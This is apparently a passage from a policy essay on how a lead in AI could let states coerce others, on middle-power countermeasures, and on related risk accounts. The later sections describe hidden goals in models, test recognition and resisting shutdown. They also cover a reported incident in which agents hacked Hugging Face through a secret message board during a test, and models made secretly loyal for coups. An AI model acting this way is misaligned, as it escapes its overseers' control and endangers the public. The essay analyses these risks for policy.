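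Gopinath's estimate suggests that such a crash would be a poor tool for the leader, because it would hurt Americans more than anyone else relative to the size of their economy. The threat of a crash could work better against the leader, since a state that controls a chokepoint, such as refined rare earths, could frighten investors long before American factories ran out of materials.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered up to then. Most commentators blamed DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model that seemed to show developers would need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and Nvidia's share price already reflected expectations of years of rapid growth, so other bad news could also have made it fall. DeepSeek's owner also runs a hedge fund, and some people speculated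 that the fund had bet against Nvidia beforehand, but no evidence of this has emerged.

A crash that damaged banks could have serious political effects. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, but they did not find the same effect after ordinary recessions. Their finding would therefore apply to an AI crash only if it damaged banks or cut off a great deal of lending. The fall in Nvidia's shares in 2025 did not cause a financial crisis.

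### How distress could give another state leverage

Most of the harm described so far would be a side effect of American companies selling AI for profit. The US government could not easily stop them from displacing Filipino call-centre workers, even if the Philippines met every US demand. Such harm therefore fails Schelling's third condition, that the target can end the harm by complying. It can still give a foreign state leverage if that state has something that would relieve the harm.

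When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, the country needed foreign loans. France offered to help if Austria abandoned a planned customs union with Germany, but Austria refused and borrowed from the Bank of England. By September Austria needed more help and gave up the plan, two days before an international court ruled against the customs union anyway. France could set conditions on relief from a crisis it had not caused, but its leverage was limited as long as another lender would help.

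A state that leads in AI could offer loans, cheap access to models or a share of AI tax revenue to a country whose outsourcing industry had collapsed, in return for a military base or a vote at the UN. AI has not yet impoverished any country, and no government is known to have made such an offer.

### Distress inflicted on purpose

A state could also cause the distress itself and then promise to stop. One method is to withdraw services that an economy relies on. No cut-off so far, including the June order on Anthropic's models, is known to have measurably harmed a national economy. The threat will grow if hospitals, banks and tax offices come to run on foreign models and lose the staff who could do the work without them.

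Predatory pricing would be slower. Country A could subsidise its developers to sell AI below cost until B's developers went out of business, then raise the price or attach political conditions to further sales. There is no good evidence that the Chinese or American government has used prices this way to gain power over another state, although Chinese companies offer very cheap models and American ones have lost billions of dollars while expanding. The strategy suits open-weight models badly because, even if B's developers closed, B could keep running the last model that A's companies published, and A could charge more only for newer ones.

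Market manipulation needs the least preparation. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 fell about 0.3% before recovering within minutes. Nobody has shown that a state was behind it. Ten years earlier, hackers who supported Syria's government took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. American shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The hackers didn't use AI or make any demand as part of the hoax.

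Both hoaxes failed quickly because reporters could see that the buildings were intact. A false rumour that a bank was running out of money would be harder to disprove, and it might come true if enough customers believed it. But A would find it difficult to use such a rumour as a threat. Once depositors start withdrawing their money, A cannot make them stop, so it can offer B little relief in return for a concession.

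## Scenario exercises and the options of dependent states

The argument that AI dominance enables coercion fails if dependent states can escape their dependence in time. No state has yet had to try this under sustained pressure, so researchers have written scenarios and run games to explore what such states might do.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future. In a war game, people play the governments or companies involved and respond to each other's moves. Both can reveal options planners had not considered, show what each side would want at a given moment, and expose steps missing from a general argument. For instance, an author who writes that Europe retaliates against Washington has to decide which governments vote for it, and may find no majority.

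Neither method shows how probable a future is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations. Another group estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason, and gave lower estimates than the first group.

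A scenario's conclusion can also follow directly from its assumptions. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. On that assumption, a middle power's lithography machines or minerals can hardly matter.

Games have similar limits. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies as AI becomes very powerful. Players tended to race each other and had trouble making lasting agreements. These findings fit the theoretical work on broken promises, but they rest on the facilitators' observations. The designers' rules also influenced which moves players found worthwhile.

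### The CIGI, Europe 2031 and Carnegie exercises

On 26 March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. Their report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, combines five rates of AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 futures, from which the organisers chose five. AI stalls in one and stops just short of AGI in another. The other three involve superintelligence, one each controlled by several rivals, by a single actor and by nobody. The organisers deliberately favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them, so the number of superintelligence scenarios is not evidence that superintelligence is likely.

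When participants imagined that the American and Chinese governments each controlled a superintelligence, some feared that the leading states would annex territory. Trump's statements in the preceding months that Canada should become the 51st state may have influenced them. When they imagined that only the United States had a superintelligence, several saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. They also considered whether the leading state might pretend to destroy its superintelligence and carry on in secret, an extreme form of the assurance problem. Even in the stalled future, they worried about foreign interference through private AI companies and about whole sectors relying on the same few systems.

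*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is a short piece of fiction, published in June 2026 by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. It runs like this:

- **2027:** Criminals use a powerful open-weight model in a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models.
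- **2028:** Washington forces the Netherlands to stop ASML selling its older lithography machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return.
- **2029:** The United States rations access to frontier AI by country and halves most of Europe's allocation. A proposal for EU trade retaliation falls short of the required majority.
- **2030:** Foreign firms buy up struggling European manufacturers, and the EU begins to break apart.
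- **2031:** Washington demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or face isolation.

By Schelling's test, the 2029 rationing is denial, because Washington is short of compute and asks for nothing, while the demands of 2028 and 2031 are coercion. The most useful part of the story may be the 2028 episode, in which Europe gives away a valuable concession because nobody has thought about what to ask for in return.

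The group says *Europe 2031* is not meant to be a prediction. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, objects that its recommendations only make sense if several premises all hold, including rapid adoption of AI across society and a lasting lead for the best models. She adds that the story describes what could be lost by ignoring a real danger but not what could be lost by preparing for one that never arrives.

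Carnegie's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) covers more possibilities. It sorts futures by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", meaning how far the leading models outperform free or inexpensive ones. The four resulting worlds are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large frontier premium. In it, developers have learned to stop rivals from training models on their models' answers, and the United States has both the means and the motive to keep the best systems from foreigners.

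The three analysts conclude that having its own chokepoint would help a middle power in almost every future, and would help most where AI threatens middle powers most. *Europe 2031* also recommends becoming indispensable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two exercises are not independent. Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, heavily influenced the plot of *Europe 2031*, and the Carnegie article links to one of his essays.

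### Building models and data centres

The table gives rough judgements about the options these exercises raise.

| Option | Main cost | Time needed | Leverage it removes | Leverage it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model of one's own | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Four years or more | Threats to withdraw foreign models | Threats to withhold chips |
| Data centres under local ownership | Chips and electricity | Six months to two years | Threats to cut off cloud services | Threats to withhold new chips or closed models |
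| Open-weight models | Compute to run them | Weeks or months | Threats to switch off everyday AI | Threats that exploit their lag |
| A chokepoint | Long investment in one industry | Decades, if it does not yet exist | Cheap cut-offs, because the target can hit back | Retaliation in other areas |
| Access contracts | Land, power and permits | One to two years | A supplier's freedom to leave | Its government's power to overrule it |
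| A coalition | Compromises with partners | Months or years | Threats against one member at a time | Offers that tempt members to defect |
| Hedging | Trust in both capitals | Months | Dependence on a single supplier | Pressure from both sides |

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a state can develop, run and govern under its own control. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes it as a once-niche concern that many governments now share.

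Leicht told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model, and that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. He calls these figures educated guesses. Rich democracies could afford this together, but they would need roughly three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. Washington could therefore block the project years before it gave anyone independence. Leicht suggests that American officials might not take the project seriously until it was too late to stop, but relying on that would put $500 billion at risk, and he doesn't expect governments to try.

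A data centre that runs existing models is far cheaper. Deutsche Telekom planned, built and opened its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in six months instead of the typical 12 to 24, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026). The company's partner is Nvidia, according to GTAI's *Industrial Strength Meets AI Infrastructure*. Germany therefore still depends on an American company for more chips, though the chips already in Munich would keep working in a dispute.

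Who owns a server matters more than where it is. If an American company owns a server in Nairobi or Frankfurt, American export law can still reach it through the parent company, as Yasmine Abdillahi points out in an article for the Atlantic Council. This is a problem for *Europe 2031*, which proposes that Europe host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, largely in partnership with American cloud companies. Frederike calculates that this would require 55 gigawatts, up from about two today, and more electricity each year than Germany used in 2024. Another critic argues in *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* that it is incoherent to warn of American control and then propose building more American infrastructure.

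### Open-weight models and their lag

A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, though it loses the newest capabilities if either cuts off access. Frederike cites Epoch AI's estimate that other developers now catch up with frontier models after three to four months on average, compared with one to two years in 2023–24. Estimates for cyber tasks range from four to seven months. These figures come from benchmarks, which developers keep in mind when training models, so the lag in real work could be longer or shorter.

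For most office work, getting a new model four months late hardly matters. A model that drafts tax letters well in June will still draft them well in October, and the ministry using it misses only four months of improvements. A threat to cut off the newest model would give that ministry little reason to change its policy.

Defence is different because the defender may face an attacker with a newer model. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at 4.7 months. At that rate, an attacker's model that is four to seven months ahead could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the defender's model can. Some gaps between models are larger, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range.

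The value of a short lead in research depends on how quickly production can follow. Leicht notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that discovering a new material a few months early brings little advantage if factories need two years to produce it. If AI speeds up production too, the leader could patent discoveries first, test products sooner and use the results to improve the next ones. States that stayed the same number of months behind would then be at a greater disadvantage each year.

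The lag could also grow if developers restrict access to leading models, because some followers catch up by training on those models' answers. Leicht thinks a country's reliable lead might then be closer to 12 months. A middle power that tried to keep up without copying would have to spend almost as much as the leader. Washington might also object to an open model four months behind the frontier, because it would make those capabilities available to every hostile group and undercut American companies' sales.

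### Holding a chokepoint

China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 showed that a state can use a chokepoint against the leader in AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the term "economic indispensability" for the general strategy of creating dependencies that make coercion self-defeating. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain.

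ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is the Netherlands' most obvious source of leverage, but stopping its deliveries would take effect slowly. An American company can switch off a model immediately, whereas the factories that make Nvidia's chips could keep using the ASML machines they already have. Withdrawing maintenance would hurt production sooner. Either step would also damage Taiwan and South Korea, which might otherwise side with Europe.

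The Netherlands is also more exposed to retaliation than China is. It relies on the United States for its defence, and ASML makes important parts of its machines in California, where American law applies. So far the Dutch government has mostly used this chokepoint at Washington's request, blocking sales of the most advanced machines to China since 2019. Still, a threat the Dutch would be reluctant to carry out can make the United States more careful, because American officials who want ASML's next generation of machines have some reason not to cut off Dutch hospitals.

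Few other countries can build a position like Taiwan's in time. Its strength in chips goes back to investments it made in the early 1980s, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht therefore suggests that countries look beyond chips for a sector that stands between AI progress and its effects in the real world. For example, people still have to test and manufacture a drug that an AI designs, and European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at such work.

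### Leicht and Caffarra on European industry

Leicht wants American developers to build the models and Europe to use its factories, data and engineering skill as leverage. He told 80,000 Hours that American companies want close partnerships with established industries, and that the resulting dependence would be mutual. He fears that Europe will instead spend its money on inferior models and close its markets, which would leave it with less to offer.

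In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that depending on American AI would make Europe a vassal. She thinks profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A manufacturer that has built its production around one American model, running on one American cloud, has none. The model would also have taken in the manufacturer's trade secrets, prices and customer contracts. Caffarra doubts that any contract could protect the manufacturer for long, and recalls that European businesses once trusted American app stores and search engines to treat them fairly.

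Dependence on an AI supplier can create what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a factory and a free open-weight model is worth 80. The factory will pay up to 20 for the American one. Once it has rebuilt its machinery around that model, switching would cost 50, so the supplier can raise the price to 70 before the factory leaves. The supplier's government could exploit the same dependence to demand a change of policy from the factory's country.

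Caffarra is right about a factory that lets itself become this dependent. The example also suggests that a factory can protect itself by keeping a second model working and switching costs low, but only if the second model is good. If the open-weight model is worth only 30, the supplier can charge 70 from the start, and refusing to integrate would leave the factory far behind its competitors. Caffarra relies on open-weight models staying close to the frontier, while Leicht worries that they may not. They therefore disagree mainly about how big Carnegie's frontier premium will be, which nobody can predict. At a lag of about four months, Caffarra's caution seems the better guide for most factories, but it is less useful to a government that needs the newest models for cyber defence.

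### Guarantees of access

A state could also try to secure access by contract. Leicht proposes in the 80,000 Hours interview that the state offer an AI developer a data centre of about one gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. If the US government later restricted exports, companies with billions invested abroad would lobby for exceptions.

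The record so far is limited. The United Arab Emirates had so much trouble getting permission to import chips that it could ask for little else. OpenAI partly withdrew from a project in Norway, which Microsoft took over. In November, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which would make such deals less attractive to them.

A promise of equal access also offers limited protection. The June order switched off Fable 5 for Americans too, so it would not have broken such a promise. Ordinary commercial contracts do not cover models that the government reserves for trusted organisations, and Leicht expects access to those models to depend mostly on meeting American security standards. Frederike argues that a guarantee is not real if Washington keeps it only while doing so has no downside.

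Because the data centre is on its territory, the host could cut the power or seize the chips if the company withdrew its models. This gives it leverage that a written promise alone would not. The arrangement resembles Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American chips abroad as a pledge of good behaviour. Seizure would deter other investors, so a host would probably threaten it only in a serious crisis.

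### Coalitions and hedging

Middle powers can keep meaningful control over their technology only by acting together, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A coalition of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could jointly threaten to withhold lithography machines and memory chips. Its members could also agree to refuse any terms that harmed another member.

Each member would have reasons to leave. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would hesitate to join because they expect to get better access from Washington on their own. The members would also compete with each other for scarce chips and investment, and Washington could break up the group by offering one of them a higher place in the queue. Leicht proposes that all members of a joint model project pay their full share on the first day, with no refund.

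Even an established bloc can be slow to respond to coercion. Since 2023 the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to retaliate against economic pressure with tariffs and other restrictions. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate a case, and member governments then have about eight weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. A company can withdraw a model within minutes, so the instrument is better at deterring a cut-off than at ending one quickly.

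Hedging means keeping relations with both superpowers so that neither can impose its terms. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that these states help the United States compete with China but be willing to switch sides if Washington refuses them the access their national security requires. The threat to switch could work if American officials mainly wanted customers and suppliers. If they saw AI as a military contest, they might treat a hedging state as a security leak and cut it off sooner. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* notes that Washington and Beijing are each divided over how military the contest will become.

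There are signs of the harsher response. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht on 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials believed had links to China. Another sign is the State Department's draft letter, which would make countries choose between Pax Silica and a Chinese initiative. Running Chinese open-weight models on local computers is a safer hedge because it does not require an alliance with Beijing.

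### States with few bargaining assets

Most of these options suit countries that already have money, chip factories or advanced industry. African governments have limited capital, few AI researchers and almost no AI data centres. Abdillahi considers several options for them in her Atlantic Council article. They could require AI companies to open regional offices and run models locally, but this might drive away useful services in health or farming. Turning to Chinese suppliers would replace one dependence with another. Building shared African research and computing capacity, which the African Union's 2024 AI strategy supports, could take five to ten years.

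Her fourth option is for African countries to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or the continent's free trade area. She considers this the most urgent option because it is the only one that could work while foreign governments are already deciding who gets access. At present each country bargains alone with Washington and the technology companies, and accepts poor terms.

A bloc still needs something to offer or withhold. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt and pushed up the price in 2025 by suspending exports. But China refines most of it, and batteries use far more of it than chips do, so withholding cobalt would put little pressure on American AI developers. Access to Africa's 1.5 billion people may be a better asset, since American and Chinese companies both want them as future customers. African governments could agree to buy only AI services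 that let them move their data and software to another supplier. They would have to agree before their hospitals and tax offices came to depend on one company's model.

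## How this account compares with other accounts of geopolitical risk from AI

A country that could withstand any American or Chinese cut-off might still be badly harmed by AI. Two great powers racing to build it could start a war by accident, its developers could lose control of it, or a small group could use it to seize power in one of the leading states. Some writers worry more about technology companies, and others about harm that nobody intends. These dangers overlap with coercion and with each other, but their remedies sometimes conflict.

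### A race between the United States and China

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Only losing the race could lead to coercion by a dominant rival. War and loss of control could happen even if no state ever gained a lasting lead.

War could come from an attack meant to stop the state leading in AI, but also from haste and confusion. Military AI would give political leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear state falling behind might hand launch decisions to a computer. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides might think they could win. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

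Racing also encourages carelessness, because it takes longer to build a safe system than an unsafe one. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is about 41%.

American politicians already argue against regulating AI by saying that China might get ahead, but there is less evidence that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that China is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that claims of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance come almost entirely from people and companies associated with the United States. The United States'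 willingness to sell H200 chips to China also suggests that its commitment to a race is uneven. But China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

### AI that escapes control

Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right. A capable system may find an unintended way to get the reward, or learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Tests may not reveal the difference, because frontier models can often recognise a test. Rendall and colleagues add that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. It could therefore do great harm without hating anyone or being conscious.

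A superintelligent system might itself bargain with states. It could hack into critical systems to gain leverage, or send its source code to governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. The AI would then be coercing states, possibly starting with the one that built it.

The best evidence so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board during a test, and concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee to contain their agents. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were apparently trying to score well on the test. The attack is strong evidence that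 a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing, but weak evidence that they would seek power over people.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. A government racing for AI dominance would probably be reluctant to give outsiders so much access.

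### A small group that seizes power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people.

A president might insist that military robots obey him personally. If developers trained the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority, some might carry out illegal orders. A company's chief executive might secretly have AI engineers make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could pass that loyalty on to later models, until loyal models controlled weapons. A few officials or executives might keep the best models for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into the army's robots or plan a takeover.

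Davidson and his co-authors consider AI much more advanced than today's, with systems that surpass the top human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. So far there is evidence only for parts of their argument, and nobody is known to have staged a coup with AI. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

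A coup in the leading state could eventually put the rest of the world under the small group that carried it out. It would also remove restraints on coercion. Voters, soldiers and companies that fear losing foreign customers can all make a government hesitate to threaten another country. A ruler who needed none of them could make threats more freely, but would find it even harder to convince anyone that complying would end the pressure.

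### Companies that put pressure on states

Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that American technology companies can increasingly coerce or influence smaller states, or offer them incentives, even when those states are deciding whether to go to war. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold an estimated 70% of the world's cloud market. In 2022 the five largest American technology companies had revenues of $1.1 trillion, almost twice those of all Australia's governments. Australia is paying Amazon about two billion Australian dollars to build a cloud for its classified military and intelligence data. A government this dependent on a company would have to consider how the company might react to a war.

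At least 18 American technology companies have helped Ukraine since Russia's 2022 invasion, often for free. Hammond-Errey sees coercion or influence whenever a company provides, removes or threatens to remove a service that someone relies on. Many of her cases would not count as coercion under Schelling's test because the company demanded nothing.

A clearer case comes from her own country. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week while parliament was considering a law to make platforms pay publishers. It restored the news after the government agreed to amend the law. Facebook used the disruption to win a concession that the government was able to make, and it did so without an advanced AI model.

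Other apparent cases of corporate power stem from government action. Microsoft's dispute with the International Criminal Court followed American sanctions, and the June order showed that Washington could make Anthropic withdraw its best models. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) discuss the claim that the world is becoming "technopolar", with companies holding powers that once belonged to states. They expect companies to cooperate and compete with states but not replace them.

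Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, similarly argue that governments and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other. A government can subsidise a company or restrict its access to chips and electricity, while a company can improve a state's surveillance and weapons or threaten to move abroad if the state regulates it. But Singh and Reuel concentrate on major powers. Australia has much less control over an American company than the US government does, so Hammond-Errey may be right about small states even if companies remain subordinate to their home governments.

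### Harm that nobody intends

In 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into deliberate misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out dangers that arise when AI changes people's incentives. For example, two nuclear powers might both improve their submarine tracking to protect themselves. Even if the systems worked perfectly and nobody misused them, each country would have more reason to fear a first strike.

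Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides these "structural" risks into three groups. Social conditions can make AI more dangerous, as when competition pushes a company to release a model too early. AI can change society, as recommendation systems may have changed politics. The two can also reinforce each other, as when distrust leads states to build autonomous weapons and the weapons create more distrust. Kilian compares AI with fossil fuels, which people used for heat and transport but which also led to polluted cities, mechanised armies and a warmer climate.

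The idea is easier to interpret than the evidence for it. Kilian cites the widespread belief that social media algorithms increase polarisation, but when researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no detectable change in polarisation. The category is also so broad that almost any danger from AI fits into it, including the AI race.

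It does help explain how states become open to coercion. Suppose 20 hospitals each choose the same American model because it is the best and cheapest. Each choice is sensible, yet one order from the US government could now disrupt all 20 hospitals.

### The six accounts side by side

| Account | Who does the harm | Means | How capable the AI must be | What people have observed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
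| Coercion by a leading state | A government with an AI lead | Threats to withhold AI or to attack | Today's for cut-offs, far more for military domination | Bargaining over chips and minerals, but no documented trade of model access for a concession | Other suppliers, chokepoints and coalitions |
| Race | Competing governments and developers | War and careless development | Today's for carelessness; fear of future AI could be enough for war | Politicians who cite rivals as a reason to deregulate, but no war over AI | Shared safety research and verifiable limits |
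| Loss of control | AI systems | Actions that people did not authorise and cannot stop | Today's for limited incidents, superintelligence for a global takeover | Agents that attacked a company during a test | Alignment research, containment and outside investigations |
| Seizure of power | Political, military or company leaders | AI that is loyal to them or that only they can use | Better than top experts in the relevant fields | Experimental models with hidden goals, but no coup | Audits, shared access and several military suppliers |
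| Corporate power | Technology companies | Offering or withdrawing services, and shaping opinion | Today's or less | Facebook's news block in Australia | Regulation and public alternatives |
| Structural | Many people making ordinary choices | Combined effects that nobody planned | Today's | Shared dependence on a few suppliers | Resilient institutions and better foresight |

The best-documented harms in the table are mostly the smaller ones. Nobody has observed an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup, but either could be far worse than losing access to a model, so a government cannot rank these dangers by the amount of evidence alone.

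### How fear of a dominant rival becomes a reason to race

Anyone who believes that the leader in AI will dictate terms to everyone else has a reason to get there first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises a policy that often follows from this belief, in which governments drop safety rules in the hope of gaining or keeping a lead. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that such leads don't last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrinking from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker rules would make it easier for hostile groups to develop biological weapons.

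Supporters of racing can answer that a lead of a few months might be decisive in an intelligence explosion. Abiri's figures are drawn from ordinary progress, so they cannot rule this out. Some of his evidence that regulation can help innovation also comes from environmental standards for cars, which are a rather distant comparison.

Whether a state should race can depend on how much harm a rival's dominance would do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose racing cuts the chance that a rival dominates from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 2% to 10%, and that losing control would do 100 units of harm. If a rival's dominance would do 50 units, the expected harm is 12 without racing (0.2 × 50 + 0.02 × 100) and 15 with it, so the state should hold back. If dominance would do 100, the totals are 22 and 20, so the state should race.

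The break-even point is 80, so officials who regard foreign domination as almost as bad as extinction could accept a double-digit risk of losing control, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared they might. If a dominant rival could extract trade concessions but not conquer anyone, the harm would be far below 80, too low to justify racing. The example also favours racing by assuming that the rival does not speed up in response.

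Aschenbrenner thought a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of that lead for safety research without falling behind. This could work if the government were willing to slow down at the right moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would be, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

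### Open release and central control

Open-weight models weaken the threat of a cut-off and make it harder for a company or a would-be dictator to keep the best AI for themselves. Yann LeCun made a similar case when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, arguing that control over distribution takes power away from individuals. Kilian accepts the concern but points out that basic retraining can remove an open model's safeguards, and that criminals and hostile states get the model at the same time as everyone else. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall it.

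A single, closely guarded AI project would give terrorists fewer chances to get hold of a dangerous model, but its government could cut off other countries' access to its AI at will. Davidson and his co-authors think a coup would be significantly more likely if only one project were developing frontier AI.

A compromise would be to let several organisations hold the best models without publishing them. Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the model in a given year, and a 50% chance of joining an embargo against some country. If they act independently, the risks change like this:

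| Number of holders | Chance that at least one leaks the model | Chance that all join the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a few holders could weaken an embargo considerably before leaks became very likely. But ten American companies would not be independent, because Washington could give them all the same order. They might still protect Americans against a coup by one chief executive. Protecting other countries from American coercion would require some holders outside American jurisdiction, which the United States would be reluctant to allow.

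Stricter government control over AI companies creates another conflict, because it could stop a company from bullying a small state but would also make it easier for the government to use the company against that state. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of its models was an exercise of unelected private power, but in a country sliding towards dictatorship, such a refusal might be one of the few remaining checks on the government.

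Research on making AI do what people want reduces the danger of losing control, but it also makes AI a more dependable tool for coercion or a coup. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share safety research even with rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research is probably the easiest of these remedies to agree on, since no state would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence.

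### Whether talk of AGI dominance is hype

Some critics think that much of this debate serves the people selling AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which tends to fade when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which relies on promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can attract money and attention for years. They also let companies present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the rightful guardians of humanity's future. Investors can even use talk of preventing disaster to present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty.

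Abiri likewise thinks the case for deregulation persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The company had an obvious interest in being the national champion that would prevent this.

But people with something to gain can still be right. Belsunces Gonçalves studied statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, which can show how they benefit from their forecasts but not whether the forecasts are wrong. Rendall and colleagues note that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were independent of the industry. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard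 to conceive of too, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. That is a good reason not to dismiss superintelligence, but it doesn't show how likely superintelligence is.

Some claims about AI have also become easier to check. AISI's cyber tests, for example, could disprove developers' claims about hacking. The criticism remains strongest against predictions of military or economic domination, which depend on systems that nobody has built. It matters much less to the argument about dependence, which does not require AGI.

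American officials have sometimes played up their country's power and sometimes played it down. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rubio told diplomats to deny that the United States had a "kill switch". Both were trying to persuade an audience, so other governments would do better to judge American power by what Washington has cut off and what it got in return.
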